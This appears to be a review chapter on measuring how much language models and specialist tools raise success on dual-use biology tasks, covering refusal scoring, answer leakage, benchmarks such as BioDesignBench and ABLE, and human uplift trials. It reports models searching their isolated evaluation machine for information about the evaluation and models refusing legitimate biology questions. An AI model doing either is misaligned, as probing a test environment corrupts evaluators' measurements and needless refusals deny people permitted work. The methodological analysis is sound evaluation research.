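*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) shows how a faulty set-up can look like a lack of ability. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, made no valid tool calls in 100 attempts. When the researchers changed the instruction to make the tool mandatory instead of optional, the model still made no valid calls, its successes fell from 31 to 15, and the software could not read 46 of its outputs. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model was unwilling to use the tool, or that the tool was harmful.

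Matched instructions remove part of this problem. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), which tests how well models understand surgical images, used the same task instruction and the same two-sentence prompt to reason first in both conditions. The tool condition added only a neutral notice that tools were available. Even so, one model, InternVL2.5-8B, scored zero without tools on five of seven measures. Researchers who see such scores should check whether the model was answering in the required format, because a baseline that fails on format can make a tool look useful even if it isn't.

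Logs are the best protection against a misleading comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for every task, whether the agent called the tool, whether the control condition could get the same information another way, and whether both conditions received equivalent information. In one of its examples, an agent completed a task without using the retrieval tool being tested, so the task contributed nothing to the comparison and the team removed it.

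Removing tasks where the model doesn't use the tool is reasonable after a pilot and before the main experiment, though the result then applies only to tasks where it does. Removing them after the main experiment would introduce bias, because ignoring a tool is one way a model can fail to benefit from it. Excluding failed attempts has a similar effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 30 attempts at a biological design task. Two ran out of time after repeated tool calls with incorrect inputs, and the evaluators excluded them from the scoring. Attempts can fail this way only when the model has tools, so the exclusion slightly favours the condition with tools.

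### Answers that search can find

A search tool may lead the model to a published solution or to the benchmark's answer key. This raises the score without making the model better at new problems. The effect on synergy is less obvious, because a person or script using the search tool without the model may find the same page.

Suppose the true success rates are 0% with neither component, 30% with the model, 20% with search and 50% with both, so the interaction contrast is zero. If the answers to a fifth of the tasks are online and anyone who searches finds them, search alone rises to 36% and the combination to 60%. The gain from adding search to the model grows from 20 to 30 points, but the contrast falls to −6. If the answers are found only when the model does the searching, perhaps because the search-only condition uses a fixed query, the contrast is +10.

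*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a way to measure how strongly a model responds to a leaked answer. It runs each task in three versions with the same tools. The clean version contains only the permitted information, the gold version adds a source with the correct answer, and the sham version adds a similar source with an incorrect one. Subtracting the clean score from the gold score shows how much a leak would help. Subtracting the sham score from the gold score shows whether the model is responding to the correct answer or merely to having another source. Both differences are necessary because the wrong answer in the sham version can mislead the model, so that version is not a neutral baseline.

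This shows how vulnerable a test is, but not how many of its answers have already leaked. Researchers can find that out by searching the logs for visits to pages with the solution and rerunning the tasks with those pages blocked. New, unpublished tasks are even safer. Leaks can also come from outside the web. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some models searched the isolated computer they were working on for information about the evaluation.

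### Refusals

Adding a tool can change how often a model refuses hazardous requests. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports refusals that appeared when a tool interface was present and disappeared when it was removed. Counting these refusals as failures would make the tool appear to reduce capability.

Part of the reason may be that several systems can block a request. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* that the provider's filters triggered most refusals before the agent began to reason. Such filters also check tool descriptions, so adding a tool could trigger a refusal before the model does anything.

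*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) separates refusals by the model's provider from refusals by any filter added later, which acts only on requests the provider lets through. Claude Opus 4.8's provider refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5's refused none. Researchers who switch off their own filter would still be measuring the effect of the provider's refusals, so they should record which system refused each request.

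Evaluators also have to decide how to score a refusal. In a hypothetical example, a model receives the same 100 requests with and without a tool, and it tends to refuse the harder ones.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| Successes | 36 | 30 | −6 |
| Success rate, refusals excluded | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Success rate, refusals scored as zero | 36% | 30% | −6 points |
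| Success rate, safeguards off | 38% | 48% | +10 points |

Scoring refusals as zero shows what someone gets from the deployed system if they ask once and give up, but it understates the risk from someone who asks again or switches to another model. Testing with safeguards off shows what the model and tool could do if the safeguards failed or someone removed them. This is the best way to tell whether the model and tool reinforce each other, but it usually requires the developer's cooperation.

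Excluding refusals measures the quality of only the answers the system gives. This is the riskiest basis for a comparison, because adding the tool may change which requests get answered. In the example, half of the apparent 20-point gain comes from the model refusing more of the hard requests. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the requests answered in both conditions, but the result then doesn't cover the remaining requests.

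### DRYLAB-Bench

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 30 scenarios that asked for hazardous changes to proteins. The models could use six specialist biological programs. The researchers scored each proposed change against existing laboratory measurements that the models couldn't see. Scores are in standard deviations from the average of all the measured changes.

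With refusals excluded, the pooled score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with repeated tool use, and 13 of the 15 models improved. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would put 10% there, so by this measure most of the models' lead over chance was present without tools.

Both scores come from the same run. Each model proposed an initial set of candidates, and the researchers recorded its top three as the no-tool answer. The same model then consulted the programs and revised its list for up to four rounds. Sharing a starting point removes chance differences between initial lists, so the comparison measures the change within a run precisely. But the prompt had already listed the tools, and a model that expects to revise its answer may put less effort into its first attempt. The models also ran with low reasoning effort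 where the setting was available, which left more room for improvement in later rounds. Both features would inflate the gain. The shared start could also reduce it if models stayed too close to their early candidates.

If the conditions were independent, each agent would start afresh and spend its full budget either with or without tools. That comparison would be noisier, but it would show what a model without tools can achieve. It would also require different statistics, because snapshots of one run are not independent and have to be analyzed by the change within each run.

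Wang and colleagues ran a separate no-tool control with the same number of rounds. It scored 0.371, only 0.012 above the one-shot answer. But the change for individual models ranged from −1.19 to +0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so with 15 models the 95% interval for the average change is roughly −0.20 to +0.22. Iteration alone could therefore account for all of the 0.116 gain or none of it. The researchers say the control is too noisy to be a reliable comparison, and they don't claim that the programs' output caused the rise.

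The researchers considered a placebo that would give each candidate another candidate's results, but didn't run it because an agent might notice the mismatch. Instead, they point out that the models cited specific evidence in 74.9% of their revision steps. This shows that the models referred to the tool's output, but not that the output improved their proposals.

DRYLAB-Bench has no tool-only condition. The researchers argue that a script which ranks every possible change with one of the programs would be doing a different task from a model that must propose changes itself. That is a fair reason to omit the condition when measuring the risk from an agent, but measuring synergy requires knowing what someone could achieve with the programs and no model, by any method. Random choices score about zero, so p0 is roughly zero, and the interaction contrast is 0.475 − 0.359 − pT + 0 = 0.116 − pT.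 The model and the programs would show synergy on the additive scale only if the programs alone scored below 0.116, and the study doesn't measure that score.

The gain also depends on how refusals are treated. When refusals count as zero, the pooled scores are 0.249 and 0.317, and the gain shrinks from 0.116 to 0.068. A harsher treatment is possible, since zero is the score of an average change. Excluding refusals can also give a model that rarely answers a large influence, because every model has the same weight. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of 90 requests, but its few answers improved by 0.467. Without this model, the pooled gain is 0.091. Wang and colleagues argue that easier tasks can't explain its high score because they standardised the scores within each set of measurements. Standardising puts the measurements on a common scale, but it doesn't make the tasks equally easy for a model.

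### Do weaker models gain more?

Across the 15 models, the gain from tools correlated at −0.42 with the score without tools. Wang and colleagues conclude that tools help weaker models most and bring all models towards a common ceiling. The correlation can't support this, because the gain is itself calculated from the score without tools. A model that does badly without tools by chance will therefore also show a large gain.

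Let A be a model's score without tools and B its score with them. Suppose both have the same standard deviation σ across models, and their correlation is ρ. Then

covariance of (B − A) with A = ρσ² − σ² = −(1 − ρ)σ²

variance of (B − A) = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of (B − A) with A = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

If ρ is 0.65, the correlation is −√0.175, or −0.42, even though the scores are as widely spread with tools as without them and the models have therefore not converged. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the correlation would be −0.71.

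The published scores don't match this example exactly. They correlate at 0.43, and their standard deviations are 0.102 without tools and 0.120 with them. If k is the second standard deviation divided by the first, the general formula is

(ρk − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2ρk)

which again gives −0.42. A common ceiling should have pulled the scores together, but they were slightly further apart with tools. Fifteen models are also very few. Even without the arithmetic problem, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.77 to +0.12.

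A simple improvement is to correlate the gain with the average of A and B. If the two scores are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the noise no longer biases the correlation. A negative value means the models' scores are closer together with tools than without, and a positive value means they are further apart. The correlation is +0.17 for these 15 models but −0.13 without Claude Fable 5, so even its sign depends on one model that answered three requests.

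A better analysis would measure the baseline and the gain on separate runs. The researchers gave each model every scenario in three wordings, which differed only in their headings. They could take the baseline from one wording and calculate the gain from the other two, then rotate the wordings and average the results. A lucky or unlucky baseline run would then have no effect on the gain. Noise in the baseline would still make any real relationship between baseline and gain look weaker, so each model would need more runs than DRYLAB-Bench provides.

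## What tests of models with specialist tools have found

DRYLAB-Bench tested models with and without specialist programs, but it didn't test the programs without a model. Most other tests of agents with biological tools measure only the combination, pMT. Several compare it with human experts working without AI, which shows whether an agent can match a skilled person but not what the agent adds to its tools. BioDesignBench also includes a fixed script that works without a language model, which is the nearest thing to a tool-only condition.

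### Choosing a tool and operating it

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested separately whether models could choose a suitable biological tool and whether they could operate one. In the first test, agents based on seven models could browse the web while answering questions about which tool to use. Many scored close to 80% on plain questions, such as which tools can design a protein. All seven did worse when a question described a specific design scenario. Refusals were common on the riskier scenarios, but they don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly every question also scored lower.

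For the second skill, the agents had to navigate a program's code, recognise what information it needed and carry out basic operations. They used two programs, one for prediction and one for protein design. The agents often completed these tasks, but most couldn't do so every time, and their reliability depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or mistakes in working autonomously. Better general software skills might solve these problems, so a new model could improve at operating biological tools without knowing more biology.

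The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail generally helped when the agents redesigned a harmless fluorescent protein. On a viral protein, many models appeared to do worse with more detail, probably because the extra detail didn't address the mistakes they were making. A measurement made with one style of instruction may therefore be wrong for more or less knowledgeable users, and it is hard to predict in which direction.

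### Scoring a protein design workflow in stages

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, divided a protein design workflow with both beneficial and harmful applications into a planning task and eight execution tasks. They supplied the correct answers from earlier stages where an agent needed them, so that an early mistake wouldn't lower later scores. Each of 15 models was given each task ten times and scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task.

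Only one of the nine tasks required the agent to run a specialist design program, and six offered no tool except web search. The overall results therefore mostly concern a model with web search.

Eleven experts attempted three of the tasks with web search and the relevant software, but without AI. The table compares them with the two best models.

| Task | Measure | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
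|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | Average score | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design program | Average score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Running a design program | Perfect scores | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Selecting the best designs | Average score | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selecting the best designs | Perfect scores | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The models' advantage was in planning and interpretation rather than in running the program. The size of the advantage depends on the measure. On the selection task, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4 but got a perfect score much less often.

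How researchers treat failed attempts matters even more. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 at running the design program, but 0.97 when the researchers excluded attempts in which it stopped early. The lower figure describes an unsupervised agent. A user who restarts the agent when it stops early might get results closer to the higher figure.

Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole workflow by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on the eight execution tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score in every attempt at four of these tasks, so only the other four lower its estimate:

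0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

or about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate is zero, because it never achieved a perfect score on one of the tasks. But a model with a true success rate of 10% on that task would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so ten attempts can't establish that Claude would never complete the workflow. The calculation also assumes that failures at different stages are independent. It may be too pessimistic for a user who can retry a stage, and too optimistic for one who has to install the software and notice errors without being given the correct answers.

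GPT-OSS 120B had the best score of any model on one of the search tasks, 0.89, while making little or no use of the search engine. This was close to an unplanned test of the model without tools. The researchers suspect that it recited the answer from its training data. If so, search adds little to that model's performance on that task, and the score is a misleading measure of tool use.

Cai and colleagues conclude that current models can substantially lower barriers to protein design. Their results make this plausible, but the only people they tested were experts. They recommend testing it more directly by comparing people at several levels of experience with and without a model.

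### Agents and experts on practical biology

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks that combine biology and programming: designing DNA fragments, writing code for a laboratory robot, and completing a dual-use task about screening DNA orders. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience attempted the same tasks without AI and averaged 0.33, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively.

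The researchers report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. This can only refer to attempts that the models didn't refuse, because three models refused every attempt at the screening task and a fourth refused more than 90% of them.

The expert scores are also easy to overinterpret. The experts spent 175 hours on 36 submissions, of which the researchers scored 34 and discarded two as incomplete. The average was almost five hours per submission, close to the five-hour limit, so many experts probably ran out of time. Some lost marks for programming mistakes rather than biological ones. The baseline therefore measures what a biologist achieves alone under time pressure. A laboratory could pair the same biologist with a programmer, which might reduce the agent's advantage.

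Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of the fragment task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did the same on the robot task. These scores can't go any higher, so testing a new tool with the same model and task would show no uplift, however useful the tool was.

In a separate laboratory check, an older model, o4-mini-high, wrote scripts for a real robot, which assembled harmless test DNA correctly in all three attempts. The success rate was lower in simulation, even though the agent there could check its work with the manufacturer's simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that the agent didn't always use the simulator thoroughly. In the laboratory, a person tried to run each script and gave the model any error messages until the script worked. Three attempts are very few, but the difference suggests that a human assistant can get more out of the same model and tools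 just by making sure the scripts are checked.

### A pipeline without a language model

*BioDesignBench*, from the Romero Lab at Duke University, has 76 protein design tasks and 17 tools. Four models attempted the tasks in an unguided mode, where they called individual tools, and a guided mode, where they called ready-made workflows. A hardcoded pipeline with no language model scored 54.2 out of 100, and a human expert scored 61.2.

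If the pipeline serves as the tool-only condition, subtracting its score from an agent's gives the model's conditional uplift, pMT − pT. This difference isolates the model's contribution only if the pipeline had the same tools as the agents and could generate as many candidate designs.

| Model | Unguided score | Difference from pipeline | Guided score | Difference from pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
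| DeepSeek V3 | 60.4 | +6.2 | 58.5 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | +1.4 | 55.3 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | −13.0 | 50.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | −46.1 | 8.8 | −45.4 |

Kim and Romero (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* that the strongest agents surpass the pipeline. This is clearer for DeepSeek V3 than for GPT-5. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. If the difference between an agent and the pipeline had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference over 76 tasks would be about ±4.5 points, a margin larger than GPT-5's lead.

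The low scores may have little to do with protein design. The leaderboard lists 75 of Gemini's 76 unguided tasks as "zero-score", which probably means that the agent delivered no usable design but still collected a few points. These tasks can't all have scored zero, because Gemini averaged 8.1 and the one remaining task could add at most 1.3 points to that average. Claude had 23 zero-score tasks unguided and 16 guided. If it earned about 7 points on each, roughly as Gemini did, it averaged about 56 unguided and 62 guided on the rest, both above the pipeline's overall average. But the rest may have been easier tasks, and the scores don't show whether the agents refused the zero-score tasks, stopped early or failed to connect to the tools.

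### Points for designs and points for procedure

A larger problem for measuring uplift is that the rubric awards 35 of its 100 points for procedure, with up to 20 for choosing appropriate tools and 15 for using them in a sensible order and adapting to the results. The other 65 points are for the designs, including 35 for their predicted quality. A fixed pipeline can't adapt, so it may lose points even when its designs are just as good. DeepSeek V3's 6-point lead could come entirely from the procedure points.

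To test how much this matters, Romero Lab reran the agents on 18 of the tasks with an instruction to check every candidate design on at least three kinds of measure. In a control condition, the agents had the same amount of computation but could use only a narrow range of measures. The table separates the procedure points from the rest.

| Agent and condition | Procedure (of 35) | Designs (of 65) | Total |
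|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, ordinary run | 24.6 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, broad checks | 30.7 | 37.4 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek V3, narrow checks | 24.2 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5, ordinary run | 14.5 | 32.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5, broad checks | 30.0 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5, narrow checks | 25.1 | 36.4 | 61.5 |
| Human expert, ordinary run | 27.6 | 29.1 | 56.7 |

Kim and Romero conclude that deeper evaluation substantially improves the agents, but nearly all of GPT-5's 16-point gain came from procedure points, and its designs scored higher in the control condition than with broad checks. DeepSeek's designs gained 3.3 points, but their points for predicted quality stayed at 16.1. The agents were instructed to do something the rubric rewards directly, so a higher total was almost guaranteed.

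In the ordinary runs, both models' designs scored higher than the expert's, but the expert followed a better procedure and so had a higher total than GPT-5, though not than DeepSeek V3. The design points depend on a structure prediction program, not a laboratory test, so the agents may only have been better at getting high scores from that program. To measure uplift, it would be most useful to compare the agents' design points with the pipeline's and test a sample of designs from each in the laboratory.

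### Does BioDesignBench show synergy?

The leaderboard has no model-only condition, but the available scores still limit what the interaction contrast could be. With neither a model nor tools there is no design to score, so p0 is zero. For DeepSeek V3 without guidance,

pMT − pM − pT + p0 = 60.4 − pM − 54.2 + 0 = 6.2 − pM

The contrast is positive only if DeepSeek would score below 6.2 with no tools, which seems unlikely. The rubric gives up to 15 points for valid, physically plausible sequences and another 5 for novelty, and a model can write a protein sequence without tools. On the additive scale, DeepSeek V3 and the tools therefore probably give less uplift together than the sum of what each gives alone.

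This result assumes a user who already has a working script. For a novice who has no script and can't operate the tools, pT might be close to zero, and the contrast would be positive unless the model does as well without tools as with them. If someone publishes a good script, the novice can run it without a model, and the apparent synergy largely disappears even though neither the model nor the tools have changed.

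*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of baseline without a language model. It compares an agent that operates Rosetta, a physics-based program for designing proteins and similar molecules, with a specialist machine-learning model. This comparison helps a researcher decide which system to use, but it doesn't isolate what the agent adds to Rosetta, because the two systems use different design tools.

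### Testing a model before release

Developers also use tests with biological tools to decide how to release a model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one such assessment, of an OpenAI model that a limited set of organisations received in June 2026. SecureBio is a biosecurity research organisation that also created ABLE and led the work on ABC-Bench. For the tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests. It also supplied a variant without trained refusals, so the testers could separate the model's capabilities from its tendency to refuse.

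The version intended for release had the best results of any tested model on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. It also refused the DNA screening task outright, while the variant without refusals achieved the highest score so far, so testing only the release version would have missed this ability.

SecureBio also asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance. If a model can write its own replacement for a tool, withholding the tool has less effect, so pMT − pM shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on whether the user has the computing power and data to train the replacement. A model-only condition should therefore specify whether the model can run code, since a code interpreter may let it build the missing tool.

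These tests compare GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models that had tools, rather than with the tools alone. SecureBio's experts judged that the model provided "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input. They based this on their own exploration of the model, without a comparison group, so the uplift can't be expressed in percentage points.

OpenAI's safeguards also affect what a user would get in practice. In a separate SecureBio test after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refused more than 90%. It answered 99% of harmless prompts. Multiplying a capability score by the share of prompts answered would not give the real success rate, because users can rephrase a request and the refused prompts may be the most useful ones.

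### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, although the company already treated the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic based its conclusion about the threshold mainly on exercises in which experts and non-experts probed the model for help, where the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

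Outside reviewers agreed in September 2026 that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they objected that the decision relied too much on a few people's judgement. Only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, though it had arranged outside checks for some other risks. Anthropic had also apparently added no automated test for this threshold since May.

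The reviewers' most specific objection is to an automated test in which the model uses tools to analyse and design RNA sequences. They estimated that the human participants received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers put the cost of an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of a related Anthropic model.

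Equal spending may not be the right standard, because expert time and tokens do different things. But the threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could easily afford more than a million tokens. If the model's score was still rising when its budget ran out, the test underestimated pMT for the users it was meant to represent. Anthropic could settle this by reporting the score at several budgets, as the reviewers suggest.

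Comparing a model's success rate with that of experts doesn't measure uplift, even with a generous budget. Suppose experts succeed in 60% of attempts with their usual tools and the model succeeds in 50% with the same tools. Experts who work with the model might still reach 75%, an uplift of 15 points. A model that outperforms the experts could also add little, if they ignore its advice or already know the information it provides.

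### Which comparison a release decision needs

The tests cover different parts of the comparison, and none of them supplies all four conditions.

| Test | Model with tools (pMT) | Tools without a model (pT) | Model without tools (pM) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, operating tools | Yes | – | – | – |
| Cai and colleagues, ABLE | Yes | – | – | Three of nine tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | Yes | – | – | All three tasks |
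| Romero Lab, BioDesignBench | Yes | Fixed pipeline | – | Yes |
| SecureBio, agentic tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | – | – | – |

A developer with a new model usually can't withdraw the biological tools that are already public. Releasing the model therefore moves users from pT to pMT, and the relevant quantity is pMT − pT. For the developer of a new biological tool, models are already available, so the relevant quantity is pMT − pM. A company that releases an agent with its own new tool built in adds both, so the relevant quantity is the joint uplift, pMT − p0.

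If users can already combine an older model with the tool, the increase in risk is the new model's score with the tool minus the older model's score with it. SecureBio's comparisons between models come close to this. Testers should use the version of the older model that users can get, with whatever safeguards it has. Testing it with its filters off would set the baseline too high and understate the new model's contribution.

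The interaction contrast matters for a different decision, whether to restrict one component to limit what the other adds. If the contrast is close to zero, restricting the tool does not reduce the model's contribution. If it is large and positive, restricting either component removes much of the other's benefit.

Conditional uplift can mislead when two developers decide separately. Suppose success is 5% with neither component, 45% with either one alone and 50% with both. The model's developer finds that the model adds only 5 points to the tool, and the tool's developer finds that the tool adds only 5 points to the model. If each releases for this reason, success rises from 5% to 50%. Both measurements are correct, but each developer has assumed that the other component will be available anyway. When neither is public, someone needs to consider the joint uplift.

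Reinforcement creates the opposite problem, because the first component released looks harmless. If the success rate is 5% with neither the tool nor the model, 10% with the tool alone, 15% with the model alone and 50% with both, the tool adds only 5 points when tested before the model exists, but 35 once the model is available. By then, users may have copies of the tool that its developer can't recall.

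### How quickly the results go out of date

The four models in BioDesignBench and the two best performers on ABLE are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Cai and colleagues expect tests of particular tools to become outdated quickly and recommend focusing on more general abilities. That would make scores easier to compare over time. But a release decision concerns particular tools that people can obtain, so developers need both kinds of test.

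An improvement in one component can change the conclusion. In an invented example from defensive cybersecurity, a company plants 100 bugs in its own software and counts how many it finds with an automated bug finder, with a language model, and with both. Without either, it finds none.

| Version tested | Model only | Finder only | Both | Model adds to finder | Finder adds to model | Interaction contrast |
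|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 20 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 50 | +10 |
| Better model | 55 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Better finder | 20 | 65 | 75 | 10 | 55 | −10 |

The original pair shows synergy on the additive scale. The pair with the better model finds more bugs but shows no synergy on that scale. The better model adds more to the finder than the old model did, but the finder adds only half as much to the better model as it did to the old one. The model and the finder no longer reinforce each other after either upgrade.

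When a new model or tool comes out, evaluators only have to rerun two of the four conditions, as long as the tasks, users and scoring stay the same. A new model changes pM and pMT, and a new tool changes pT and pMT. Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench Leaderboard* accepts new models and lets tool developers replace the 17 standard tools while the tasks, agent software and rubric stay fixed. Comparing two sets of tools this way shows which is better for a given model, but to measure pMT − pM, a developer would still have to run the model with the biological tools switched off.

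## Trials with human participants

The agents in BioDesignBench chose and ran the design programs themselves. When a person does the task, they decide whether to ask the model, whether to use the tool, and which of them to believe. The person is a third component, and because each component can be present or absent, there are eight combinations.

| | Neither | Tool only | Model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
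| **Person takes part** | p0 | pT | pM | pMT |
| **No person** | Nothing happens | Fixed script | Model's own answer | Autonomous agent |

The top row shows results from human trials, and the bottom row shows results from agent experiments. Scores can be higher or lower in the top row because a person can correct a model's mistakes or overrule its right answers. The bottom row is empty for practical laboratory work because a language model can't physically handle the equipment.

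### What an internet-only control group can show

Most human trials compare people who have the internet with people who have the internet and a model. If the internet counts as the tool, such a trial estimates only pT and pMT, which give the model's conditional uplift. The interaction contrast also depends on pM − p0, the model's uplift for people who have no internet, which can't be estimated from these two groups however many participants they include.

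The trial still limits the contrast under two mild assumptions. If the model doesn't lower success for people without the internet, pM is at least p0 and the contrast can't exceed the conditional uplift. If the internet doesn't lower success for people with the model, pM is at most pMT and the contrast can't fall below −pT. A trial that finds 20% success with the internet alone and 50% with the internet and the model is compatible with any contrast from −20 to +30 points.

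If people almost never succeed without the model or the internet, p0 is close to zero, and the result depends on pM, the share of people who succeed with the model but no internet. In this example, the model and the internet would show additive synergy only if pM were below 30%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a dual-use virology workflow. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI-written summaries in search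 results.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. At the internet group's observed rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

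After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a regression to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the more useful figure because it implies that a tripling is unlikely. But these results apply to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of training in using them.

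The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Only the second result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the estimated effects are similar, with risk ratios of 1.25 and 1.28. The first analysis is more trustworthy because it keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups. People may stop attending because their assigned help isn't working, so the groups that remain can differ in ways other than the help they received.

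If nobody could culture cells with neither a model nor the internet, the two show additive synergy on this task only if fewer than 13.5% of people would succeed with a model and no internet. That seems unlikely, since participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with models searched the web less often, so the models seem to have replaced some searches, but not demonstrations of how to do things by hand. A person with a model and no videos might therefore do much worse than the instructions would suggest.

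Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This suggests some uplift, but the 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones.

Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and benefit. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

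*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with five people in each group and a harmless bacterial task. Three of the five people with ChatGPT and the internet finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, at least three of them would be in the ChatGPT group by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four in the ChatGPT group and three in the control group, and a laboratory test confirmed the product for three and two people respectively. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap because more of the control group failed the first time.

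### A novice with a model against the model alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and longer computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Some worked with the internet alone and some had access to several models. They report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high and a conditional uplift of about 12 percentage points.

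This effect is much larger than in the laboratory trial, but the task was text-based, which suits a language model better, and required no manual skill. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The experts answered outside the trial, without models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology task for which everyone received the most relevant scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supplied paper removed most of the need for a model's help. If so, the paper replaced the model, and the result shows how much conditional uplift depends on what the control group has. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

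The models often did better without the novices.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

A novice who always copied the best model's answer would match its score, but on LAB-Bench the novices scored 18 points lower. Some probably asked a weaker model, phrased the question badly or overruled a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, although the study did not assign anyone to defer. The novices and models showed no synergy on LAB-Bench, as Vaccaro and colleagues define it, because together they scored below the better of the two alone.

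Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, is the exception, as novices using the models outscored the models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth with a person adds more on open-ended problems. But the novices could search the web, while the models alone had to answer in one attempt from a plain prompt. A few participants also found the exam's questions posted online in full. The researchers then ended data collection on that test early, but web access may still explain part of the novices' lead. To isolate the person's contribution, the researchers would have to give an agent the same models, web access and time as the novices.

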